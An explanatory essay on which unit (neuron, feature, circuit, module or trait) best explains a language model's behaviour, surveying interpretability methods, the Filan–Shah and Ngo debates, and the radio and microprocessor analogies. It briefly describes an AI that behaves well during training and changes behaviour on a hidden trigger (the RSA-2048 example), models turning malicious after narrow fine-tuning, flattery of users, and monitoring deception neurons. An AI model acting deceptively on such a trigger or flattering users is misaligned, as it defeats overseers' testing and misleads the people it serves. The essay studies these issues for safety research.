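# Neurons, circuits, modules or traits: which unit explains the behaviour of a large AI model

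## What a language model is made of, and what counts as explaining it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers specify how it learns to do this, but they do not write the rules it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability). They start from random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers over trillions of predictions so that the correct next word becomes slightly more likely each time. Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining and altering the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

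Any explanation of this kind needs a unit of analysis, the kind of thing it describes. The unit might be one number inside the network, a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, a chain of parts that work together, or a disposition of the whole model. Researchers disagree about which to use. The choice matters in practice because someone who monitors the wrong unit may miss important behaviour.

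### The parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 2-2B, the small open model that Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues studied in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), uses lists of 2,304 numbers and has 26 layers.

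The layers do not replace the list. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, so that at every token position there is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If h is the residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer does two things in turn (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model uses one more multiplication to turn the running total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each part only adds to the total, so a researcher can split the final result into each part's contribution.

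Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers derived from the residual stream. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it can draw on, and the closer the match, the more weight it gives to the value at that position. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the first position. In this way, a head can carry the information that a subject is plural forward to the position where the model has to choose a verb.

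The feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. W₁ usually expands the residual stream into a longer list. The function σ is the nonlinear step; a common version replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of the list after that step is a neuron. W₂ then turns the neurons back into a list of the original length. Usage varies here: Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call any entry of any such list a neuron. The narrower sense has a reason behind it. Since σ acts on each entry separately, the individual entries matter to the computation, whereas no operation singles out the individual entries of the residual stream in the same way.

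Weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers in tables such as W₁. A large model has billions of them or more, and they stay the same for every input once training has ended. Activations are the values that neurons, heads and layers take on a particular input. Editing a weight changes the model permanently, while editing an activation affects only a single run.

A researcher with access to the model can record all of these numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, this record is not an explanation, because nobody can use it in raw form to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. An explanation has to compress the record into a form that people can use to make such predictions.

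The simplest compression beyond the single neuron is a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, or of entries of the residual stream, treated as one quantity. If two neurons have activations 2 and 5, and a direction gives them weights 0.6 and 0.8, the value along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The same weights can be used to change the activations. Adding 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second moves the activations one unit along the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Directions are useful because networks seem to store more properties than they have neurons by using overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. They are harder to find than neurons because a researcher can test a model's neurons one by one, but there are infinitely many directions.

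### Four operations

Most experiments on the inside of a model combine four operations.

Researchers use probing to find out what information they can read from a model's activations. They collect activations on texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a simple classifier to them. The classifier's weights define a direction in activation space. A common measure of the classifier's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Mueller and colleagues warn that probing returns many false positives for this reason.

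In ablation, researchers switch off part of a model and record what changes. The crude version sets an activation to zero, but zero is not a neutral value for a neuron that normally has a different activation, so many researchers substitute the neuron's average. Ablation identifies any part whose loss does damage, even if the part explains little about the behaviour being studied. For example, switching off a neuron that responds to the word "dog" may make the verb "is" less likely after "dog", but the neuron reveals very little about how the model handles grammar in general. Ablation can also make an important part look dispensable. Quanta Magazine describes cases of self-repair, in which other components take over the work of the deactivated one.

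Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that has to continue "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". A researcher runs both prompts, takes the activation of one part from the second run, inserts it into the first, and measures how much the difference between the probabilities of "is" and "are" changes. The prompts differ only in grammatical number, so a large change suggests that the part is involved in handling number. But patching finds only the parts that respond to the contrast the researcher chose to test.

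Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it, to change what the model does. Gemma 2-2B normally wraps its output in code-formatting marks whenever it is asked for JSON, a data format. Galeone and colleagues added one direction to the residual stream in layers 20 to 25, at about 0.6% of the size of the activations, and the marks disappeared on every test query while the answers stayed correct. Formatting is an easy case for steering. Almost any direction will change something if it is added strongly enough, so careful comparisons also measure how much steering disturbs unrelated text.

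### Predicting, attributing and changing

People ask at least three different things of an explanation. It may have to predict what the model will do on untried inputs, identify the parts that caused a behaviour, or allow a targeted change that leaves everything else alone. With a mechanical clock, someone who knows the cause of a behaviour can usually predict and change it too. But an explanation of a neural network can meet one of these demands and fail another, and experiments have now shown most of the ways this can happen.

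A component can help predict a network's behaviour even if it works against that behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 very small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a network could score perfectly by checking either one. The test strings had equal numbers in the wrong order, as in "))((", so the two rules gave different answers. On strings like those in training, some attention heads distinguished the positions at which closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings, so the heads help predict which rule a network will follow. But ablating these heads showed that some types suppress the nesting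 rule.

In the same experiments, the effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar ones, which casts some doubt on causal findings as a guide to new cases. These are toy networks, so they show that the separation can happen but not that it is usual. There is also evidence that causal findings do help. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes to forecast whether a language model will answer correctly on shifted inputs by checking whether it still uses the mechanism found on ordinary ones, and tests such forecasts on five tasks. Li and colleagues themselves cite its finding that causal features predicted errors better than non-causal ones. So knowing the cause often helps with prediction but does not guarantee it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026)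 still lists detecting failures on unfamiliar data among the significant challenges for current methods.

Earlier work had already found a gap between attributing a behaviour to part of a model and changing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. It located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and random noise on the tokens for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few places at a time, and the places where the probability recovers are those that hold the information. They next overwrote each fact by editing the MLP weights of one layer, and repeated this at different layers. Edits did not work best where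 the trace was strongest. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised the figure to 94.8%. Edits in the early and middle layers worked well even for facts that the tracing had placed elsewhere.

Similarly, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best steers the model towards it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) examined this question in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose that one entry of the residual stream holds a truth signal plus some unrelated fluctuation, and that a second entry holds only the same fluctuation. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the fluctuation. Pushing along the detector's direction therefore changes both entries, even though true and false statements differ on average only in the first.

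Their experiment covers the whole range between the two cases with one formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ records how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is an adjustable number. A low λ gives a direction that corrects for irrelevant variation, which is what a detector needs, and raising it moves the direction towards the plain difference of averages. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best λ was higher for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, with the disturbance to neutral text held constant. The exact best λ for steering was much less stable.

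The plain difference of averages isn't a reliable method either. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of averages separated real from invented names perfectly, but when they steered with it, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two cases changed nothing. This is only one small model and one behaviour, but it suggests that a perfect detector may not work as a control.

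Being able to change a model's behaviour also doesn't prove that we can explain it. Retraining all of a model's weights can alter almost anything it does without showing how the model does it. Even a precise intervention may not give a full explanation. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

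### The unit as a choice

There may be no single best unit to describe if different goals call for different units. Mueller and colleagues take this position in a survey that sorts the field by mediators, the internal parts or quantities through which an input affects an output. They measure a mediator's influence by setting it to another value and recording how much the output changes. They consider a mediator good if it explains behaviour with few parts, covers a wide range of inputs, affects little besides the behaviour in question and accurately reflects what the network computes.

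No type of mediator does well in every respect. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but each contains too much to make a readable explanation. Neurons are built into the network and can be counted, though many respond to several unrelated things. Directions can be more precise and easier to interpret, but finding one usually takes a separate fitting procedure, which may pick out a pattern the network does not rely on. The survey therefore recommends fine-grained directions for understanding a behaviour without a prior theory of it, while layers, heads or neurons may be enough if the aim is only to find where to make an edit. It also suggests looking for coarser units, such as regions that span several layers.

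The behaviour to be explained matters as much as the purpose. A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin". After fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples, a model can become malicious on subjects the examples didn't cover. It is far from obvious that one unit can explain both a single answer, produced at one identifiable moment, and a general disposition that may appear in any conversation.

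From the smallest to the largest, the candidates are:

- **Neuron:** one number computed inside a layer, after the nonlinear step.
- **Feature:** a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction.
- **Circuit:** a subset of the model's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour.
- **Module:** a group of parts that have strong connections to each other, or that do one job together.
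- **Trait:** a general disposition of the whole model, such as flattery or malice, whose strength a direction may track.

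## Mechanistic and modular understanding

Researchers disagree about which end of this range to start from. Some take what is usually called a "mechanistic" approach, starting with the smallest parts and hoping to build up to an account of the whole model. Others take an approach that can be called "modular", looking for large regions with recognisable jobs and accepting that the inner workings of those regions may stay unknown for some time. Not everyone uses these terms in the same way.

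### Starting from the parts

The best-known statement of the mechanistic framing is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about an image classifier called InceptionV1. Most interpretability work at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* instead proposed spending thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and the weights between them. Olah and colleagues compared this to the use of the microscope in biology, where seeing cells led researchers to ask different questions about organisms.

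"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (Olah et al., 2020) made three claims and called all of them speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal, mainly that detectors for curves and a few other simple patterns had turned up in several image models. If that claim were false, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

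So even this founding text did not treat the neuron as the basic unit, although single neurons were often the most convenient directions to examine. Someone can therefore object to interpreting neurons one at a time without rejecting the mechanistic framing.

Their account of curve detection illustrates the kind of explanation they wanted. Certain neurons in an early layer each respond to curved edges at one orientation. As the image is rotated, these neurons gradually stop responding and neurons tuned to the next orientation take over. Each neuron receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from detectors with the same orientation are positive along the path of a curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. The weights from detectors with the opposing orientation are negative. The researchers then set such weights by hand, and their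 version behaved much like the trained one. This is a demanding test, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

Someone who understands a circuit this well should be able to predict the effect of editing one of its weights. But the explanation covers a very small part of what the network does. Olah and colleagues accepted this, and expected that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Using circuits to explain a model's overall behaviour depends on that expectation, because the essay's own examples explain only how the network detects curves, dog heads and cars.

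### The cost of understanding everything

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), was using the word "mechanistic" before the essay appeared. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) dates his first post on the subject to June 2018. He used "mechanistic transparency" to mean tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal description of an algorithm, so that its developers could read it without running the system. He later added a note acknowledging the influence of the early experiments behind the circuits research, so the two proposals were not independent.

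Filan gave his reasons in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). He wanted developers to check, before deploying a powerful system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He doubted that behavioural tests could settle this, because a dangerous system may do harm while people are still observing it, and training in simulated situations leaves out much of what the system will meet in the world. One of his examples is RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factorised. A system could behave well throughout training and then act differently once it sees the factors, which its developers could not have shown it. Filan concluded that the check has to use facts about the system's structure that are available before it runs.

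Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that analysing networks was useful but doubted that this kind of understanding would be practical for developers. In his reply to Filan, he compared neural networks with laptops, which engineers design to be understandable and universities have put great effort into explaining. Neural networks have neither advantage, yet even with laptops, Shah did not think that he had a mechanistic understanding after years of training in computer science.

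Shah also thought the work of understanding a network would probably grow faster than the network itself. The work might grow only in proportion if the network divides neatly into modules, but people may find the modules hard to recognise even where they exist. He estimated that human labour already made up more than 99% of the cost of a mechanistically transparent image classifier. In a later comment, he roughly estimated the cost of training such a classifier at $50 and the cost of analysing it at $2.5 million (ten person-years at $250,000 a year), or 50,000 times as much.

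Filan replied that the cost of training also grows faster than the network. He took his figures from research on scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's error, its size and the cost of training it. The error falls roughly as C^(−0.05) when the training cost C is the limiting factor, and as N^(−0.08) when the number of parameters N is. If both limits apply together, then

C^(−0.05) ∝ N^(−0.08), and so C ∝ N^1.6

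On this estimate, a network with ten times as many parameters costs about 40 times as much to train, so the cost of understanding it could also grow 40-fold without taking a larger share of the budget. Filan was not sure that one can combine the two relations this way, but Shah found the estimate reasonable. The estimate does not lower the starting ratio between the cost of understanding a model and the cost of training it. However, Shah's ratio comes from a pioneering effort on a model that was very cheap to train, and he expected later efforts to cost less.

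The two also disagreed about what it takes to understand a laptop. Filan thought it was enough that the companies that make laptops understand them. Shah doubted that anyone could explain how a laptop starts up, all the way down to its logic gates. Filan answered that nobody needs to, as long as someone understands each intermediate subsystem and someone understands how the subsystems combine. At that level, the gates can be treated as reliable apart from occasional random errors. Shah gave up the example but still objected that manufacturers came to understand laptops part by part over many years, whereas training produces the whole network at once and the analysis can only start afterwards.

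Filan's answer puts him closer to the modular position than the word "pseudocode" suggests. He was working on ways to make networks more modular and to identify their modules, and he and Shah agreed that modules would make a mechanistic account easier to produce. But the modules would still be a step towards a full explanation, whereas on the modular view a map of the modules is valuable even if it never leads to one.

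### Starting from the regions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in 2021. He started from neuroscience, which has linked language, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular brain regions without explaining in detail how those regions work. The French physician Paul Broca connected the loss of speech with damage to part of the left frontal lobe in 1861, before anyone knew how nerve cells signal to one another.

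Ngo thought that an equally coarse map of a neural network might help with safety directly, as well as showing researchers where to look more closely. If developers knew which neurons were responsible for pursuing goals or for deception, they might be able to monitor those neurons or, as he proposed, remove them. He thought this was much more achievable than reading a network's specific thoughts.

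Ngo distinguished two ways a system can become modular. In architectural modularity, engineers assemble a system from several networks and train each on its own objective. A robot might have one network for recognising objects and another for choosing movements. In emergent modularity, a single network develops distinct parts during training. This is the relevant kind for most language models, because engineers specify the layers and attention heads but usually train them all together without assigning each one a function. He said emergent modularity requires the weights to have a modular structure and the modules to correspond to particular functions. He called the evidence for this correspondence mixed. The circuits in InceptionV1 seemed to support it, but neurons that respond to several unrelated things counted against it.

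Some readers questioned Ngo's opening comparison with brains. A researcher can inspect every weight in a network and calculate how a small change to any of them would alter the output, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Neuroscientists may rely on coarse maps partly because they cannot get finer ones. Ngo weakened his opening claim in response, although he said he still believed the original version.

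The two framings also have different uses. Developers could use a map of regions to find which part of a model is involved in a behaviour, and perhaps to change that behaviour crudely. The map would help less with predicting what the model will do on an unfamiliar input, since that usually depends on how the region works. A complete mechanistic account would serve all of these purposes, if someone can produce one.

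### Four senses of "module"

Much of the disagreement about modules comes from people using the word in different senses. Ngo's two conditions correspond to two of these senses, and there are at least two more.

In the structural sense, a module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. Ngo took this definition from Filan and colleagues, who used graph clustering methods to look for such groups from the weights, without needing to know what any group did.

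In the functional sense, a module is a group of parts that does one job together. To identify one, a researcher has to specify the job and show, for example by ablation, that the group does it. Ngo acknowledged that the parts could in principle be scattered across the network with little connection between them, but expected that in practice the connections would reveal most modules.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" more strictly, for mental faculties that are encapsulated, meaning that they work with their own restricted information and cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the usual example. A person who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Ngo did not require encapsulation, and trained networks often lack it even where they have a clear division of labour. For example,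 InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, but the two pathways inhibit each other at each step.

Engineers often use "module" to mean a part that they can change or replace without disturbing the others, like the battery in a torch. Filan relied on this sense in his exchange with Shah. Shah had objected that any simplified account of a component leaves something out, and that the omissions could hide a dangerous problem. Filan replied that developers could retrain each module separately to fit their account of it more closely. He hoped that the remaining errors would then be unrelated, and would make the system perform worse rather than fail catastrophically. Developers also need this independence to remove a harmful module without side effects.

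A group of neurons can be a module in one of these senses and not in another. In one of the later middle layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, several neurons that mostly respond to dogs carry the car signal between them, and no neuron is dedicated to cars. Later layers can recover the signal as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. These neurons do a definite job together, so on a generous reading they form a module in the functional sense. But switching them off to stop the network recognising cars would presumably damage its recognition of dogs too, so they are not a module in the engineer's sense. Subtracting the car direction from their activations might do less harm, but the unit would then be a direction rather than a group of neurons.

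Finding structural modules, which are tightly connected clusters in a network's weights, does not by itself show that each cluster has a single function or that it can be removed without disrupting the rest of the network.

### Mechanisms of any size

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) use "mechanistic" for an approach motivated by their view that research on explainable AI has concentrated too much on fragments and neglected the system as a whole. "Mechanistic" therefore does not simply mean concerned with small parts, as opposed to "modular" for large ones.

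Kästner and Crook criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods for separate situations. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour to estimate which features of an input mattered most to a decision. Another kind of method produces counterfactual explanations, which might tell a rejected loan applicant what changes to the application would have reversed the decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but object that the results do not together explain how the system works, and so give little guidance about what it will do in a new setting. To explain that, they argue, researchers need to find the system's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour.

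They call this "mechanistic" in the sense used by philosophers of science, for whom a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. Each part may be a mechanism in turn. The circulation of the blood depends on the heart, the heart on muscle fibres, and the fibres on proteins that slide past one another. A biologist can give a mechanistic explanation at any of these levels. Kästner and Crook take this nested picture from the philosopher Carl Craver. They explicitly allow components spread over many neurons and do not require every explanation to go down to the parameters.

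As a result, some researchers class the same work as mechanistic and others don't. In representation engineering, researchers look for high-level concepts and processes in a model's internal activity. Zou and colleagues, who proposed it, present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which they understand as breaking a network down into circuits, but Kästner and Crook count it as mechanistic.

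Kästner and Crook draw a broader conclusion than their examples support. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and people could fool it by sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple. A method that highlights the important part of the image would pick out the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond to both images and text. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but the explanation relied on individual neurons. Kästner and Crook's main case is the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which has about 50,000 parameters and lies within the network's first five layers. They offer it as a proof of principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can describe the functional organisation of an entire network, let alone one as large as a current language model.

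Definitions from within the field differ in a similar way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the mechanistic approach as causal and bottom-up. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to concern the neural network itself and not the software around it, to refer to things that really exist, to trace causes step by step without gaps, and to be open to refutation, but does not specify the size of the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the variables in such an explanation are generally features rather than neurons or parameters, and that researchers have to posit these features and then discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

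The requirement that an explanation have no gaps rules out a purely modular one. A map that shows which region of a model handles deception, but not how, leaves a gap in the causal explanation at that region. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanations with explanations by purpose, such as the statement that the heart is for pumping blood, and a map of this kind seems closer to an explanation by purpose. On this reading, the mechanistic and modular framings differ mainly in whether an explanation can stop before it shows how the parts work, and they could differ in this way even if both used parts of the same size.

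### Three meanings of "larger"

The claim that safety-relevant properties belong to units larger than neurons needs similar care. "Larger" could mean that a unit contains more neurons, that it affects more of the model's behaviour, or that people describe it in more abstract terms. A unit that is larger in one of these senses is often larger in the others, but not always.

A single neuron in InceptionV1 seems to respond to dog heads from any angle, even though "dog head" is an abstract category compared with edges and colours. The curve circuit has many more parts but detects curves, which are much simpler than dog heads.

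The number of neurons in a unit is also a poor guide to how much the unit affects. Ablating 500 neurons changed nothing in the experiment by Galeone and colleagues, whereas a single direction can affect whether a model refuses requests. That direction is one quantity, but it may give some weight to every entry in the residual stream, so whether it is small depends on which of these is counted. A unit with wide influence isn't necessarily abstract, either. The first feed-forward block of a language model processes every token, so damage to it could disrupt almost anything the model writes, even if the block does nothing more abstract than sort out word fragments.

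A description can also become more abstract while covering the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of description: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. A pocket calculator adds numbers. It may do so digit by digit, carrying where necessary, and its transistors perform each step. All three descriptions cover the same transistors. Researchers already know a neural network's implementation completely, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for explanations at the two more abstract levels.

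They distinguish this from how abstract a feature's meaning is. A feature that represents a sophisticated concept is still a low-level unit compared with the circuit it belongs to. They also warn that it may be difficult, or even impossible, to turn correct explanations of low-level units into explanations of higher-level ones, although they think research may overcome this limit. If it doesn't, statements about behaviour won't break down into statements about circuits as expected, even if the work on individual circuits is accurate.

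The evidence needed to show that a trait such as flattery is too large for neuron-level analysis therefore depends on what "too large" means. If it means that flattery involves many neurons, researchers have to show that no small set of neurons accounts for it. If it means that flattery has a wide influence, they can alter the trait and count how many other behaviours change. If it means that flattery is more abstract than neurons, the claim is about vocabulary, and it holds if "the model is trying to please the user" predicts the next answer better than a list of active features does. That could be true even if the flattery depended on only a handful of neurons.

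## Analogies with radios, microchips and brain scans

Much of the argument over units relies on comparisons with other complicated systems, mainly a broken radio, a microchip, a computer's memory and a scanned brain. These comparisons support a narrower conclusion than the usual suggestion that the smallest parts of a system are the wrong place to look for an explanation of the whole, and in places they also count against large units.

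### Repairing a radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, complained that biologists seemed to understand cells less as they published more. In his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, about 10,000 papers appeared every year, and more than 23,000 papers on one protein, p53, had only made its role more mysterious. To test biologists' methods on a problem with a known solution, he imagined them trying to repair an old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex cell signalling pathway has molecules.

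The biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and then remove them one at a time to see what stops the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long, extendable metal object. Another finds radios that play without this object but need one made of graphite. The two laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, and each result was correct for one position of the switch. Similarly, an ablation experiment that uses only one kind of prompt establishes what a language model needs only for that kind of prompt.

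Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of the parts, their connections and the effects of removing each one. Lazebnik thought this would be enough to repair some faults. If a cylinder is red in working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably help. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, which changes neither their appearance nor their connections. The catalogue would be little use for this kind of fault, but a trained repairer could still fix it.

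The repairer can do this because engineers draw devices in a standard, quantitative notation. A circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance but not its colour. Someone who knows the notation can recognise a familiar group of parts, such as an amplifier, in a radio he has never seen. He needs to know what signal should enter and leave each group. If a clean signal goes into the amplifier and a distorted one comes out, he can rule out the tuner. He can also ignore the physics inside a transistor, because any replacement with the same rating will work. The radio in the story stayed broken, partly because its diagram was missing.

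Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells the story with an engineer who traces the parts, draws the diagram and then knows enough to build a copy. In this version the wiring seems to be all that anyone needs, which may be true for an engineer who already knows what resistors and capacitors do in combination. Researchers have the complete wiring of a language model in its weights and know exactly how each neuron responds to its inputs, but they mostly lack the engineer's stock of familiar patterns.

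The radio is therefore a poor argument against explaining a system by its small parts. The engineer's diagram consists of small parts, and he recognises the amplifier from them. Lazebnik objected to the biologists' vocabulary, which described components by their looks and apparent importance. Describing whole sections of the radio in the same way would have been no better.

The comparison also assumes that the device has a correct way of working. But a language model that flatters its users has not broken down, because training produced the flattery along with everything else the model does, and nobody has a diagram of how the model would work without it. We also can't learn from radios whether the flattery is more like a burnt component, carried by a few neurons, or like bad tuning, dependent on small differences in a great many weights.

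Some biologists would reply that cells are too complex for an engineer's approach. Lazebnik answered that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one. Fifteen years later, two researchers tested this idea on a real device.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other engineers had already photographed the chip's circuits through a microscope and written a simulator that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran the start of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulated chip and treated each game as a behaviour.

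People understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the contents of its registers (small stores that hold one number each) or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

The first major test was a lesion study, the equivalent of ablation. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so the paper has a small slip somewhere.)

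Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and disabling it stops any game whose code needs that operation before the first frame. It is therefore misleading to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because disabling it stops only Donkey Kong. The label also depends on which games the experimenter tries. If Donkey Kong were the only one, every transistor it needs would get the label, and each extra game could only shorten the list, although the chip would stay the same. The label also wouldn't help much in predicting whether an untested game will run. Even the 1,565 transistors that made no difference may still be needed, since this test would miss a transistor that matters only later in a game.

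Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Playing a whole game uses many operations at once, as does almost anything an animal does in a laboratory. Researchers who study language models have more control over the task, because they can write two prompts that differ in only one respect.

The other analyses also found misleading patterns. The researchers counted how often each transistor switched on, much as neuroscientists count a neuron's electrical spikes. Some transistors appeared to respond strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that the paper presents is directly involved in setting that brightness. Pairs of transistors looked almost independent, but assuming independence gave badly wrong predictions for a group of 64. An automatic analysis of the wiring around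 three registers sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.

Coarser measurements did no better. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brains, but these were a by-product of the computation. The researchers then tested whether past activity in one region improved predictions of later activity in another, a common test for influence between brain areas. It correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

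One of Jonas and Kording's analyses resembles the search for directions in a language model. They described the activity of all the transistors as combinations of six patterns, some of which closely followed real signals, including the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They identified these patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list, they would have had to guess what the patterns represented. Even after identifying the patterns, they did not think they had learned much about how the chip processes information.

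In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording didn't accept a map of modules as an explanation, although their idea of a good explanation seems to favour larger units, since it mostly ignores individual transistors and describes modules such as registers. Disabling the whole graphics chip might show roughly what it is for, but they objected to calling that understanding, and they made the same objection to locating functions at any scale. Engineers can explain how each module's output depends on its input, which the lesion study did not show.

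Perhaps they just needed different experiments. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests controlling the inputs to small groups of transistors and recording the outputs. A researcher could start with one transistor, work out the logic gates, then an adder, then the other modules, and combine the results with the wiring diagram. Olah and colleagues explained curve detection in a broadly similar way, working upwards from the weights between neurons. But the procedure depends on finding the right groups, and Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy like the chip's.

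A larger problem with treating the chip as a stand-in for a neural network is that the chip contains nothing specific to Donkey Kong. The game's code comes from a cartridge, and the chip's designers finished the chip before any of the three games existed. A language model's weights, however, hold what it has learned, so a neuron specific to one subject is at least possible.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops a related objection. Computer designers seal the layers of a system off from one another so that the same program can run on different hardware, and someone designing a transistor gives no thought to the rules of a game. Training a network involves no such separation, because it gradually adjusts all the weights according to how well the whole network performs. The essay suggests that this ties the parts more closely to things in the outside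 world, and that this is why examining single units has been more rewarding in brains and networks than in the chip. Its examples include human neurons that respond to a particular celebrity and the millions of interpretable features that researchers have extracted from commercial language models.

The neuroscientist is guessing about the cause, but the results do differ, and that makes the chip look like an unusually hard case for these methods. The analogy fits better when a behaviour comes from the prompt. If a user asks for an answer in the voice of a pirate, ablation may find parts that are necessary for the voice, but these may just be the parts that follow instructions about style. If so, calling them "pirate neurons" would repeat the mistake about Donkey Kong.

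### Reading a computer's memory

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, made a more ambitious case against low-level analysis in a 2024 dialogue. In one example, a person has to work out what a program is doing by watching the computer's working memory (RAM). The program uses a hash table, and the person has never seen anything like one.

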